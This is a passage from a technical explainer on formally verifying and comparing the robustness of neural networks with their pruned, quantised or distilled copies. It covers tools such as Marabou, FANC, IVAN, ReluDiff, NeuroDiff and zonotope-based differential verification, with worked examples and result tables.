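To find out whether the sparse networks were really more robust, Baninajjar and colleagues ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on their smallest pair. They posed 1,800 questions, asking whether each of 200 images could be mistaken for each of the nine wrong digits.

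| | Sparse network robust | Sparse network not robust | Sparse network: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Original not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Original: timeout | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Marabou proved the sparse network robust in 1,237 cases and the original in 41. But in 927 of the 1,237, Marabou timed out on the original, which may well be robust there too. The sparse network is provably better in 269 cases, where it is robust and the original has a counterexample. It can have lost robustness in at most 27 cases, where Marabou timed out on both networks. So the sparse network is more robust, though we don't know by how much. This comparison worked only for a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. On the larger networks, Marabou timed out in over 75% of cases.

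Sparsity alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers also tried nine versions of a digit network with 10% to 90% of the smallest weights removed, and none was easier to verify than the original.

### Separating the two effects

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) argue in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that complete verification is the faithful way to compare two networks' robustness, and that incomplete verification can lead to the wrong conclusion. This is right if the complete verifier finishes, but under a time limit complete verification also favours whichever network is easier to analyse. α,β-CROWN can be run as a complete verifier, but Le and Cao stopped it after five minutes and did not report how many failures were counterexamples and how many were timeouts. We therefore can't tell whether their heavily pruned digit networks were less robust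 or just harder to verify.

A fair comparison needs three counts for each network: the regions proved, refuted and undecided. If the verifier proves 60 of 100 regions for one network and refutes 45 for another, the first is robust in at least 60 and the second in at most 55, so the first is more robust however the undecided regions turn out. Attacks help because each successful one moves a region from undecided to refuted.

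But the attacks must be equally strong against both networks, and quantisation can weaken them. Many attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that gradients tend to vanish in quantised networks, making them look more robust than they are. Reusing attacks made for the original network can also make the copy look too robust. In one setting, Duncan and colleagues found that only 52% of the attacks that fooled the original also fooled its 8-bit copy. They suggest that quantisation could serve as a defence, but an attack aimed directly at the copy might have succeeded more often.

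### Reusing one network's proof for another

Verifying every pruned or quantised version of a network from scratch takes a lot of computation. Since the versions resemble the original, a verifier can save time by reusing parts of the original's proof.

FANC, a tool that Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) describe in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reuses the later layers of a proof. It works as follows:

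1. Run a sample through the original network up to some middle layer, and draw a box around the neurons' values there.
2. Enlarge the box for as long as the verifier can prove that every point in it leads to the right class. The result is called a template.
3. Adjust the template for the candidate, and prove once that every point in it still leads to the right class there.
4. For each input region, compute the candidate's bounds only up to the middle layer. If they fit inside the template, the proof is complete. If not, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

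For example, suppose a neuron computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. Its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If compression changes the first weight to 4, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.4, which fits in any template that held the original range. If the weight becomes 6, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.6, and the shortcut works only if the template extends to 2.6.

FANC proves at least as much as the verifier it is built on. The median speedup was 1.55 times for quantised networks and 1.48 times for pruned ones, excluding the time to create templates. With that time included, the speedup for verifying an original and one quantised copy ranged from 0.99 to 2.35 times. The speedup disappears once the networks differ too much. On a fully connected digit network, it fell from 2.78 times at 60% pruning to 1.09 times at 70%, and there was none at 80%.

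FANC also gave no overall speedup on regions where every pixel can vary, the kind most comparisons of two networks use. It works best when it can reuse one template for many regions. An attack on a two-by-two patch of pixels gives 729 regions for a single digit, one for each position of the patch, whereas a δ-neighbourhood gives only one.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that can handle δ-neighbourhoods. When IVAN verifies the copy, it reuses the tree of splits that branch and bound built for the original. In the paper's small example, proving a claim about either network from scratch takes four splits and nine bound computations. Starting from the original's finished tree, the verifier needs to bound only the five final pieces for the copy. IVAN also drops splits that barely improved the original's bounds, which leaves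 three pieces to bound. If a piece can't be proved for the copy, the verifier continues splitting it, so the method remains sound and complete.

On digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average. For the convolutional networks, which had up to 9,508 neurons, the speedup was 1.87 to 3.21 times with 16-bit weights and 1.25 to 1.78 times with 8-bit weights. IVAN saved the most time on hard regions, in one case cutting it from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, but took slightly longer on easy ones. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of five networks. It also requires both networks to have the same neurons, so it can't be used for distilled networks or those with whole channels removed.

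Both tools only reduce the computation needed for the candidate's separate proof, and neither proves anything about how the two networks relate. IVAN can even bias a comparison slightly in the candidate's favor, because the candidate's search reuses information from verifying the reference network. Under the same time limit, IVAN solved up to four more problems per network than the ordinary verifier.

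Later work has mostly shared proofs between regions of one network. BaVerLy, by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, is a complete verifier that analyses similar regions together from a middle layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, it removes a region that may have caused the failure and retries with the rest. This was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying regions one by one, and it applies equally to both networks in a comparison. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that careless reuse of templates can make verification slower. Their tool, FastCert, selects which layers should have templates and uses none where they are unlikely to help. It was 1.3 times faster on average than an existing method of reusing templates.

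## Proving that one network is correct whenever the other is

Verifying each network separately is usually too imprecise to prove directional implication in a region where both networks make mistakes. We have to compare the two networks' outputs on the same input instead, for all inputs in the region at once.

Engineers who update models already count the violations on test samples. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term negative flip for a sample that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the earlier heartbeat example with 93 new errors in 1,000 beats, the negative flip rate would be 9.3%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends negative flips to robustness by counting samples where the old model withstands attacks and the new one doesn't. Directional implication is the claim that a region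 contains no negative flips.

### From odds to relative margins

In their 2025 paper on local implication, Baninajjar and colleagues start with the odds a network gives to the correct class i against a rival class j, which is the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels:

e^(fᵢ) / e^(fⱼ) = e^(fᵢ − fⱼ) = e^(Mⱼ).

The candidate's odds are e^(M′ⱼ) for the same reason. Dividing the candidate's odds by the reference network's gives e^(M′ⱼ − Mⱼ), and the logarithm of that is the relative margin:

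M′ⱼ(x) − Mⱼ(x) = (f′ᵢ(x) − f′ⱼ(x)) − (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)).

For example, the normal beat with a margin of 0.7 has odds of about 2.01 in the reference network. If the candidate gives the beat logits of 1.5 and 0.5, its margin is 1.0 and its odds are about 2.72. The candidate's odds are 1.35 times the reference network's, and the logarithm of 1.35 is 0.3, the difference between the margins. Taking the logarithm removes softmax and leaves a sum of logits, which a linear program can minimise.

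If the relative margin is at least zero for every rival class, the candidate's margins are at least as large as the reference network's, so the candidate classifies x correctly whenever the reference network does.

We have to check the correct class's margin over every other class. Suppose the correct class is A, and the logits for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) in the reference network and (2, 0, 3) in the candidate. The candidate's margin for A over B is 2, up from 1, but it predicts C. The paper's formal corollary covers only one pair of classes, which is enough with two classes but not with more. The experiments check the margin over every other class.

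### Finding the worst input

So far x was a single input. To cover a region around a sample s, Baninajjar and colleagues look for the input with the smallest relative margin. For each rival class j, they minimise M′ⱼ(x) − Mⱼ(x) subject to three conditions:

- x lies in the δ-neighbourhood of s.
- The reference network's layers turn x into its logits.
- The candidate's layers turn the same x into its logits.

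The two networks share only the input variables. They can have different numbers of layers and neurons, as long as they take the same inputs and distinguish the same classes, so the method also works for distilled networks.

ReLU makes the second and third conditions nonlinear, and solving the problem exactly is impractical for all but small networks. The researchers therefore relax it:

1. Propagate bounds through each network to find the range of every neuron's input over the box.
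2. Write both networks as linear equations and inequalities, using the triangle relaxation for unstable neurons.
3. For each rival class, solve the resulting linear program for the smallest relative margin.
4. If none of these minima is below zero, the candidate's margins are at least as large as the reference network's throughout the region, which proves both margin preservation and directional implication.

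As with a single network, the relaxation can only lower the minimum. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

A second linear program, with the networks swapped, gives an upper bound on the relative margin M′ⱼ − Mⱼ, because the largest value of M′ⱼ − Mⱼ is the negative of the smallest value of Mⱼ − M′ⱼ. With ten classes, bounding the margin on both sides takes 18 linear programs per sample.

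### A proof where both networks err

In an example with two classes and one input x between −1 and 1, suppose the reference network's margin is 2x + 0.5 and the candidate's is 2x + 1. The reference network is wrong when x is below −0.25 and the candidate is wrong when x is below −0.5, so a single-network verifier would correctly report that neither is robust.

Analyzing the two networks separately bounds each margin on its own. The candidate's margin lies between −1 and 3, and the reference network's margin lies between −1.5 and 2.5. The worst combination is −1 for the candidate and 2.5 for the reference network, which gives a relative margin of −1 − 2.5 = −3.5 and proves nothing. But no input produces this combination, because the candidate's margin is −1 only at x = −1 and the reference network's is 2.5 only at x = 1.

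Joint analysis uses the same x in both formulas, and the x-terms cancel:

(2x + 1) − (2x + 0.5) = 0.5.

The candidate's margin is 0.5 larger than the reference network's on every input, so the candidate is correct wherever the reference network is. The converse is false, because the candidate is also correct for x between −0.5 and −0.25, where the reference network is wrong. At x = −0.4, for example, the candidate's margin is 0.2 and the reference network's is −0.3.

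Baninajjar and colleagues prove that separate analysis never gives a better lower bound than joint analysis. At any x, the candidate's margin is at least its minimum over the region and the reference network's margin is at most its maximum, so the difference between the margins is at least that minimum minus that maximum. The two bounds are equal only when a single input attains both the candidate's minimum and the reference network's maximum.

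A shared input helps more when the two margins change at similar rates. If they have slopes a and b on this interval, separate analysis gives the relative margin a range of width 2(|a| + |b|), but the true width is 2|a − b|. With equal slopes, joint analysis reduces the width to zero. With slopes of 10 and 1, it reduces the width only from 22 to 18, even though both margins always rise and fall together.

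### Adding up bounds

A lower bound slightly below zero can still be useful. If the relative margin is never below −0.2, the candidate is right on every input where the reference network scores the correct class more than 0.2 above every other class. Baninajjar and colleagues use zero as their threshold but note that the method works with others, so we could choose a tolerance in advance.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a similar tolerance to transfer a proof from a pruned network to the original. It assumes that each logit differs by at most τ between the two networks everywhere in the region (τ is not a confidence threshold here), so each margin differs by at most 2τ. If the pruned network's smallest margin is above 2τ, the original is robust, and if it is at or below −2τ, the original isn't.

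This transfer works only where the first network is robust by a large enough margin, and it ignores logit changes that cancel out. For example, adding 1 to every logit makes τ = 1, so the transfer can't prove correctness for margins of up to 2, even though every margin stays the same and the relative margin is exactly zero. Bounding the relative margin directly avoids this loss of precision.

Proofs of margin preservation combine across stages of shrinking because relative margins add up, and this also works with bounds other than zero. Write M for the original's margin over some rival, M′ for the pruned network's and M″ for the margin after the pruned network is quantised. At every input,

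M″ − M = (M″ − M′) + (M′ − M).

If the first bracket is at least r throughout the region and the second is at least q, their sum is at least r + q. With r = −0.1 and q = 0.3, the final network's margin is at least 0.2 larger than the original's, even though quantisation reduced it. Both proofs must cover the same region and use the same correct class.

The same argument works for the bounds from the linear programs, provided that both programs relax the pruned network in the same way. Any pair of relaxed outputs for the first and last networks at some x can be combined with a relaxed output of the pruned network at that x, and the two bounds then add as before. Comparing the first and last networks directly therefore gives a bound at least as good as the sum. The chain is mainly useful when the proof for an earlier stage already exists, for example because a manufacturer supplied it with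 the pruned network.

### Requiring correctness instead of larger margins

The method so far proves margin preservation. To prove only directional implication, Baninajjar and colleagues suggest in a footnote that we minimise the candidate's margin alone and constrain the reference network's margin to be positive. The search then covers only inputs that the reference network classifies correctly.

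The footnote gives this for one pair of classes. With many classes, the problem for each rival j becomes:

- Minimise M′ⱼ(x).
- Keep x in the box and both networks' layers as before.
- Require Mₖ(x) ≥ 0 for every rival k, including j.

If the minimum is positive for every j, the implication holds. If the constraints have no solution, the reference network is never right in the region, so the implication is vacuously true. For ten classes, requiring the reference network to be right adds nine inequalities to each linear program, which is few compared with the thousands that describe the networks.

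The table compares three candidates with the reference margin 2x + 0.5 from the example above. The reference network is right when x is above −0.25.

| Candidate's margin | Separate lower bound on relative margin | Joint lower bound on relative margin | Candidate's margin where the reference network is right | Does the implication hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 | −3.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | Yes |
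| x + 0.5 | −3 | −1 | above 0.25 | Yes |
| 2x + 0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 | falls to almost −0.2 | No |

The second candidate has a smaller margin than the reference network for every positive x, so margin preservation fails. Its decisions are still better, but only the constrained version proves this.

Each problem has to include the reference network's constraints for all rival classes, because that network can score the correct class above one rival and still score another rival higher. Suppose the correct class is A and x again lies between −1 and 1. The reference network's margins are x + 2 over B and x over C, so it is right when x is positive. The candidate's margin over B is x + 0.5. If we require only that the reference network score A at least as high as B, every x qualifies and the candidate's margin over B can fall to −0.5. Adding the same requirement for C leaves only non-negative x,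 and the candidate's margin over B is then at least 0.5.

Linear programs can't express strict inequalities, so the constraint has to be Mₖ ≥ 0 instead of Mₖ > 0. This matters if both networks have the same decision boundary. For example, if the candidate's margin is half the reference network's, the candidate's minimum margin is 0, on the boundary, so a test for a positive minimum fails even though the implication is true. Requiring the reference network's margin to be at least 0.01 raises the minimum to 0.005, which proves the implication for all but the closest decisions.

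### How the two versions are related

We can also enforce the constraints by putting them in the objective. Choose a non-negative weight γₖ for each rival k and minimise

M′ⱼ(x) − (γ₁M₁(x) + γ₂M₂(x) + …)

over the whole region. Where the reference network is right, all its margins are positive, so the expression is never larger than M′ⱼ(x). Its minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on the candidate's margin over j at those inputs. For a feasible linear program, the best choice of weights gives exactly the same answer as the constraints would.

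Margin preservation is the special case where γⱼ = 1 and all other weights are zero. In the second row of the table, that choice gives −1, but a weight of ½ gives (x + 0.5) − ½(2x + 0.5) = 0.25, which proves the implication. In the example with three classes, the proof for B needs a weight of 1 on C. The constrained version chooses the best weights automatically, so within the same relaxation it can prove the implication wherever margin preservation can and often elsewhere too. (In the boundary case where the minimum is exactly zero, a positive weight is enough to show that the candidate's margin is positive.)

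*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights to verify single networks with constraints on their outputs. Its algorithm, INVPROP, improves the weights by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, without a linear programming solver, and is now part of α,β-CROWN. In principle, INVPROP could handle two networks merged into one with a shared input, since the reference network's margins are then outputs of the merged network.

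INVPROP also uses output constraints to tighten the bounds on earlier neurons, which would help here. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the reference network's margin be ReLU(x) − 0.5 and the candidate's x − 0.25. The reference network is right when x is above 0.5, where the candidate's margin is above 0.25, so the implication holds. A single linear program doesn't prove it:

1. The ReLU is unstable, and the triangle allows its output y to be as large as (x + 1)/2. Requiring y − 0.5 ≥ 0 therefore excludes only negative x. At x = 0 the candidate's margin is −0.25, and the proof fails.
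2. However, the first step showed that no negative x can satisfy the constraint. With x between 0 and 1, the ReLU is always active and y = x.
3. The constraint now requires x ≥ 0.5, so the candidate's margin is at least 0.25 and the proof succeeds.

Ordinary bound propagation would miss this because it makes only one pass, from the input to the output. Kotha and colleagues report that, on a control problem, repeating the tightening narrowed the bounds on one hidden layer by a factor of about 100. A comparison of two networks might benefit less, because δ-neighbourhoods are already small and the reference network is often right in most of them.

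### Results on fully connected networks

Baninajjar and colleagues tested margin preservation, not the constrained version. Their reference networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons each and were robustly trained. They also compared convolutional networks. They used the first 100 test images of each data set and kept only those classified correctly, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) had done for single networks in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

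There were four kinds of candidate:

- nine pruned networks, without 10% to 90% of the smallest weights
- four quantised networks, with 16-bit floating-point weights or 16-, 8- or 4-bit integer weights
- nine distilled networks with a single layer of 20 neurons, each trained at a different temperature (a setting that softens the probabilities the small network learns to imitate)
- a sparse network made with the researchers' own VNN method

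The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the relative margin for δ = 0.01. Positive numbers mean that the candidate has the larger margin. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so the signs are reversed here.)

| Data set and candidate | Separate analysis | Joint analysis | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pruned | −6.84 to 3.14 | −2.64 to −1.06 | 84.2% |
| MNIST, quantised | −5.20 to 5.17 | −0.68 to 0.65 | 87.2% |
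| MNIST, distilled | 12.37 to 26.00 | 14.50 to 23.92 | 30.9% |
| MNIST, VNN | −4.66 to 4.83 | −1.94 to 2.11 | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pruned | −0.31 to 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.04 | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, quantised | −0.29 to 0.29 | −0.07 to 0.07 | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 2.97 to 8.09 | 3.14 to 7.91 | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VNN | −0.35 to 0.08 | −0.29 to 0.01 | 30.9% |

Joint analysis gave tighter bounds in every case. For quantised MNIST networks, the average bounds from separate analysis allow the candidate's margin to be up to 5.20 smaller than the reference network's. Since e^5.20 is about 181, the proof would cover only inputs for which the reference network assigns the correct digit at least 181 times the probability of any other. With joint analysis, the ratio is e^0.68, or about 2.

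The gain was much smaller for distilled networks, especially on CIFAR-10, partly because their margins vary on a different scale. Separate analysis adds the widths of the two networks' ranges. A quantised network behaves almost like its reference network, so each accounts for about half of the 0.58 in the CIFAR-10 quantised row, or 0.29. For the distilled networks, separate analysis gives a total width of 5.12, which leaves about 4.83 for the distilled network alone. Even if the two margins always increased and decreased together, the width of the difference couldn't be less than 4.83 − 0.29 = 4.54. The largest possible reduction was therefore about 11%, and joint analysis achieved 7%.

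By the same estimate, a reduction of about 76% was possible for MNIST, but joint analysis achieved 31%, so the difference in scale explains less of the result there. The distilled networks probably respond to different features of the image, or the relaxation hides some of their similarity.

The paper also gives standard deviations for the widths, but these are hard to use. For distilled MNIST networks at δ = 0.001, it reports a joint width of 0.899 ± 33.011. We get 33.011 by combining the standard deviations of the lower and upper bounds as if the bounds were independent. But a sample with a high lower bound also has a high upper bound, so the true spread of the widths is likely to be much smaller.

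The computations used the commercial solver Gurobi on a laptop with eight processor cores. The table shows the average time per sample in seconds.

| | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pruned or quantised | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| MNIST, distilled | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pruned or quantised | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 15.0 | 18.1 |

At 43.9 seconds each, 100 samples take about 73 minutes. CIFAR-10 takes longer because its images have 3,072 input values instead of 784. Distilled networks take less time because the linear program contains one large network and one tiny one instead of two large ones.

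### What the implication rates measure

The paper's rates of "established implication" are the shares of samples on which the linear programs proved margin preservation. The table gives the full results for the ordinary network and the two networks trained to resist attacks of size 0.1 and 0.3.

| | Margins proved at least as large as the ordinary network's | As the 0.1 network's | As the 0.3 network's | Certified accuracy, δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.04 |
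|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0% | 1% | 100% | 89% | 17% |
| Trained against 0.1 | 57% | – | 20% | 100% | 99% | 29% |
| Trained against 0.3 | 57% | 42% | – | 100% | 99% | 87% |

The implication rates are for δ = 0.001, where each network implies the other two on every sample. If the rates measured directional implication, all six would be 100%, but they range from 0% to 57%. The 0% means only that the method never proved that the ordinary network's margins are at least as large as the 0.1 network's.

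We could change any of the six rates to 0% or 100% by rescaling one network's logits, which doesn't change its decisions. Since all margins are positive throughout these regions, multiplying the logits by a large enough number makes that network's margins larger than the other's everywhere, and multiplying them by a small enough positive number makes them smaller. The linear programs would also prove the larger margins if their bounds show that the network is correct.

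Baninajjar and colleagues interpret the implication rates as an early sign of differences in robustness. They point out that the 0.3 network does better than the 0.1 network both in implication rates at δ = 0.001 (42% against 20%) and in certified accuracy at δ = 0.04 (87% against 29%). Both measures favor the same network in all three pairs, but the sizes of the gaps don't correspond. The 0.1 network and the ordinary one have the most lopsided implication rates, 57% against 0%, yet their certified accuracies at δ = 0.04 differ by only 12 points. The 0.1 and 0.3 networks have more balanced implication rates, but their certified accuracies differ by 58 points.

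Margins alone can't measure robustness, which also depends on how fast the margins change with the input. Scaling up the logits increases both in proportion, so the network fails on the same inputs as before.

The results for compact networks have the same problem. On MNIST, the more heavily a network was pruned, the more often the researchers could prove that the original was correct whenever the pruned network was. They suggest that lightly pruned networks are too similar to the original for either to have larger margins throughout a region, or that sparser networks are easier to analyse. Another possible explanation is that removing weights shrinks the logits, and with them the margins. At δ = 0.01, the pruned networks' margins were on average between 1.06 and 2.64 smaller than the original's.

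The distilled networks do best on both data sets, and the researchers call them a favourable option for compact devices. But on MNIST the average lower bound on their relative margin is 14.50, which corresponds to odds about two million times as high as the reference network's. Since the distilled network has a single layer of 20 neurons and the reference network has seven layers of 200, the distilled network is more likely to be overconfident than to be that much better at recognising digits.

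For quantised MNIST networks, the result depends on very small differences in margin. At δ = 0.001, the original's margins were on average between 0.010 and 0.023 larger, which changes the odds by 1% to 2%. The paper concludes that the quantised networks imply the original more often than the reverse. This is true of the margins, but losing 0.02 of margin changes a decision only if the original was almost undecided. A tolerance of 0.1, about four standard deviations above the average loss in margin, would probably accept most of these networks.

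Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) wrote in the paper's preprint, *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, that their results rebut earlier studies, including those by Duncan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which suggested that pruning and quantisation preserve or even improve robustness. Smaller margins don't rebut those studies, because they measured whether decisions change, and a network can keep every decision while its margins shrink. The 2025 paper doesn't repeat the claim.

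Margins still matter when a model is updated. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) argues that smaller margins make negative flips more likely, because slight shifts of the decision boundary can then overturn even confident predictions. Margins also matter if the logits are later disturbed by a known amount. For example, if rounding on a device can change each logit by up to 0.05, a prediction with a margin above 0.1 cannot change, and a candidate with larger margins is better protected. Comparing margins across networks makes sense when the disturbance is the same size in both.

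The constrained version would give more useful rates for the question of new errors. Rescaling either network's logits doesn't change which inputs satisfy the constraints or whether the candidate's smallest margin is positive. At δ = 0.001, all six rates in the table would be 100%, as long as the linear programs are precise enough to prove each network correct on its own.

The constrained version would be more informative at δ = 0.04, where the networks differ. The 0.3 network is provably correct throughout 87% of the regions, so in at least those regions it is correct whenever either of the others is. The same holds for the 0.1 network in at least 29% of the regions and for the ordinary network in at least 17%. Proving it in the remaining regions would require a joint analysis of the networks, which the paper doesn't report for this δ.

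### Where the joint linear program loses precision

Sharing the input doesn't remove all the imprecision, because the linear program relaxes each network's neurons independently. In the earlier triangle example, the linear program allowed one of two identical neurons to output ½ less than the other for the same input. For the same reason, the method may fail to prove that a network's margins are at least as large as those of an identical copy.

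The effect seems to grow quickly with δ. For quantised MNIST networks, increasing δ from 0.001 to 0.01 widened the separate ranges about tenfold, from 1.00 to 10.36, as we would expect if the margins were roughly linear. The joint ranges widened about a hundredfold, from 0.013 to 1.33. If the difference between the networks were also roughly linear, its range would have grown only to about 0.13. Most of the extra width probably comes from the relaxation, because a larger box makes more neurons unstable, and the linear program treats each one separately from its nearly identical counterpart in the other network.

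Even complete verifiers have trouble comparing identical networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) includes a benchmark called TwinStream, with 81 small networks. Each one subtracts one stream of neurons from an identical copy and adds a positive constant. The verifier must prove that the output is positive, which is true because the output always equals that constant. Of the methods tested, a mixed-integer program did best and splitting the input box did worst. A method that estimates the benefit of splitting each neuron while holding the others fixed also did poorly, because splitting one neuron strongly affects those correlated with it.

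*ReluDiff* (2020) attributes much of the imprecision of ordinary verifiers on pairs of networks to this kind of early approximation, which discards the relationship between the two networks before their outputs are compared. If the networks have matching neurons, a verifier can instead bound the difference between each matching pair, layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that this method gives an output difference of exactly zero for two copies of a small network.

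## Tracking the difference between two networks layer by layer

Differential verification bounds the difference between matching neurons of two networks at every layer. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero and stays zero until the first layer where their weights differ.

Researchers developed the method to prove ε-equivalence between networks with the same layout, such as a network and its pruned copy. The first two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, appeared in 2020. VeryDiff, a later tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses a different kind of bound and can also prove claims about the predicted class.

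### Why separate bounds drift apart

Subtracting the formulas of two linear functions accounts for the input they share, as it did for the margins 2x + 1 and 2x + 0.5. *ReluDiff* uses 2.1x and 2x, with x between −1 and 1, to show how a ReLU breaks this approach. Without ReLUs, the difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

With ReLUs, we can't simply subtract the formulas, because ReLU(2.1x) is not linear when x can have either sign. ReluVal, an earlier verifier for single networks, replaces such a ReLU's output with its range, which is 0 to 2.1 for ReLU(2.1x) and 0 to 2 for ReLU(2x). These ranges don't record that both outputs depend on the same x, so subtracting them gives a difference between −2 and 2.1, when the true difference is between 0 and 0.1.

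Later layers multiply this error by their weights, and their own unstable neurons add to it. As a test, *ReluDiff* merges two identical networks into one that outputs their difference, which is always zero. ReluDiff proves in less than a second that the difference stays below a small ε. ReluVal ran for several hours without proving this, and DeepPoly, another single-network verifier, can't prove it at all.

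### Pairing the neurons

Let x be a neuron's value in the first network and y its counterpart's value in the second. If the next layer multiplies them by w₁ and w₂ and adds the biases b₁ and b₂, the new difference is

(w₁x + b₁) − (w₂y + b₂) = w₁(x − y) + (w₁ − w₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The new difference is the old difference times the first network's weight, plus the weight difference times the second network's value, plus the bias difference. For example, suppose the two networks have values x = 3.1 and y = 3, weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1.9, and no biases. The new difference is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, which matches w₁x − w₂y = 6.2 − 5.7. For a neuron with several incoming connections, we sum the first two terms over all the connections and add the bias difference once.

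We still need a range for y, but a rough one is enough if the weights are close. If y can range from 0 to 10 and the weights differ by 0.01, this widens the range of the difference by only 0.1.

A ReLU also never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If x is larger than y by d, then ReLU(x) is larger than ReLU(y) by d when both are positive, by 0 when both are negative, and by an amount between 0 and d when only x is positive. Since 2.1x and 2x differ by at most 0.1, so do ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x).

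*ReluDiff* works through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. The second network is a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The first input lies between 4 and 6 and the second between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the copy. After the ReLU, the original's value lies between 0 and 9.3 and the copy's between 0 and 10, so bounding the two values separately only shows that the copy's is at most 9.3 lower or 10 higher. But the copy's input to the ReLU is larger by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is at most 1.1, so its output is between 0 and 1.1 higher.

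At the output layer, the separate intervals allow a difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Merging the networks and running ReluVal on the result narrows this range only to between −21.36 and 19.13, while ReluDiff narrows it to between −0.53 and 6.81.

The tool proved 745 of 842 claims about networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognising human activity from phone sensors, while no other tool proved more than 413. Each claim covered only the target class's logit, so it was weaker than ε-equivalence of all the outputs.

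### Sloping bounds on the difference

ReluDiff often has to replace a formula with constants when a neuron in either network is unstable. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, bound the difference with linear formulas instead. Suppose the difference D before the ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. After the ReLU it lies between

(D − u) · (−l)/(u − l) and (D − l) · u/(u − l).

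As D increases from l to u, the lower line rises from l to 0 and the upper line rises from 0 to u. Every value between 0 and D lies between the two lines.

In one example comparing ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, a neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ in one network and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the other, with both inputs between −2 and 2. The difference before the ReLU is 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff uses these two constants as its bounds after the ReLU. NeuroDiff's bounds are 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 and 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2. Across all inputs, they also span −0.4 to 0.4, but at any particular input they are 0.4 apart instead of 0.8. Because NeuroDiff's bounds depend on x₁ and x₂, terms can cancel in later layers.

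Sloping bounds leave some error too, and Paulsen and Wang reduce its effect by representing some of the uncertain differences with variables. Suppose a difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and later layers multiply it by 1 along one path and by −0.9 along another before adding the results. If we keep only the ranges, we can conclude only that the total lies between −0.38 and 0.38. But if we call the difference s, the total is s − 0.9s = 0.1s, which lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

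Each name makes the matrices larger and the computation slower. NeuroDiff also doesn't let one name's definition refer to another, so introducing a new name removes the earlier ones from that neuron's formula. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of names and prioritizes the first layers, because errors there have the most layers left in which to grow.

The table shows how much each step helps on Paulsen and Wang's example network, which again has two hidden layers of two neurons.

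| Method | Bounds on the output difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | −21.83 to 21.12 | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 | 5.67 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 | 3.39 |
| Sloping bounds and names | −1.65 to 1.18 | 2.83 |

Pairing the neurons accounts for most of the improvement here, but the later steps halve the remaining width. In comparisons of 49 networks with copies whose weights were truncated from 32 to 16 bits, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff, and its bounds were up to five times as accurate.

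### Zonotopes

VeryDiff gives every approximation error its own name. It does this with zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value by a formula

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ.

A zonotope describes each neuron's value with a formula c + g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ, where the centre c and the coefficients g₁ to gₙ are fixed numbers and each symbol e can take any value between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 0.5e₁. All neurons share the same symbols, and the zonotope is the set of all combinations of neuron values that the formulas allow. A neuron's range extends below and above its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

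Linear layers cause no error, because we can apply the weights directly to the centres and coefficients. An unstable ReLU does. If its input z lies between l and u, the zonotope replaces ReLU(z) with

λz − ½λl − ½λl · e_new, where λ = u/(u − l).

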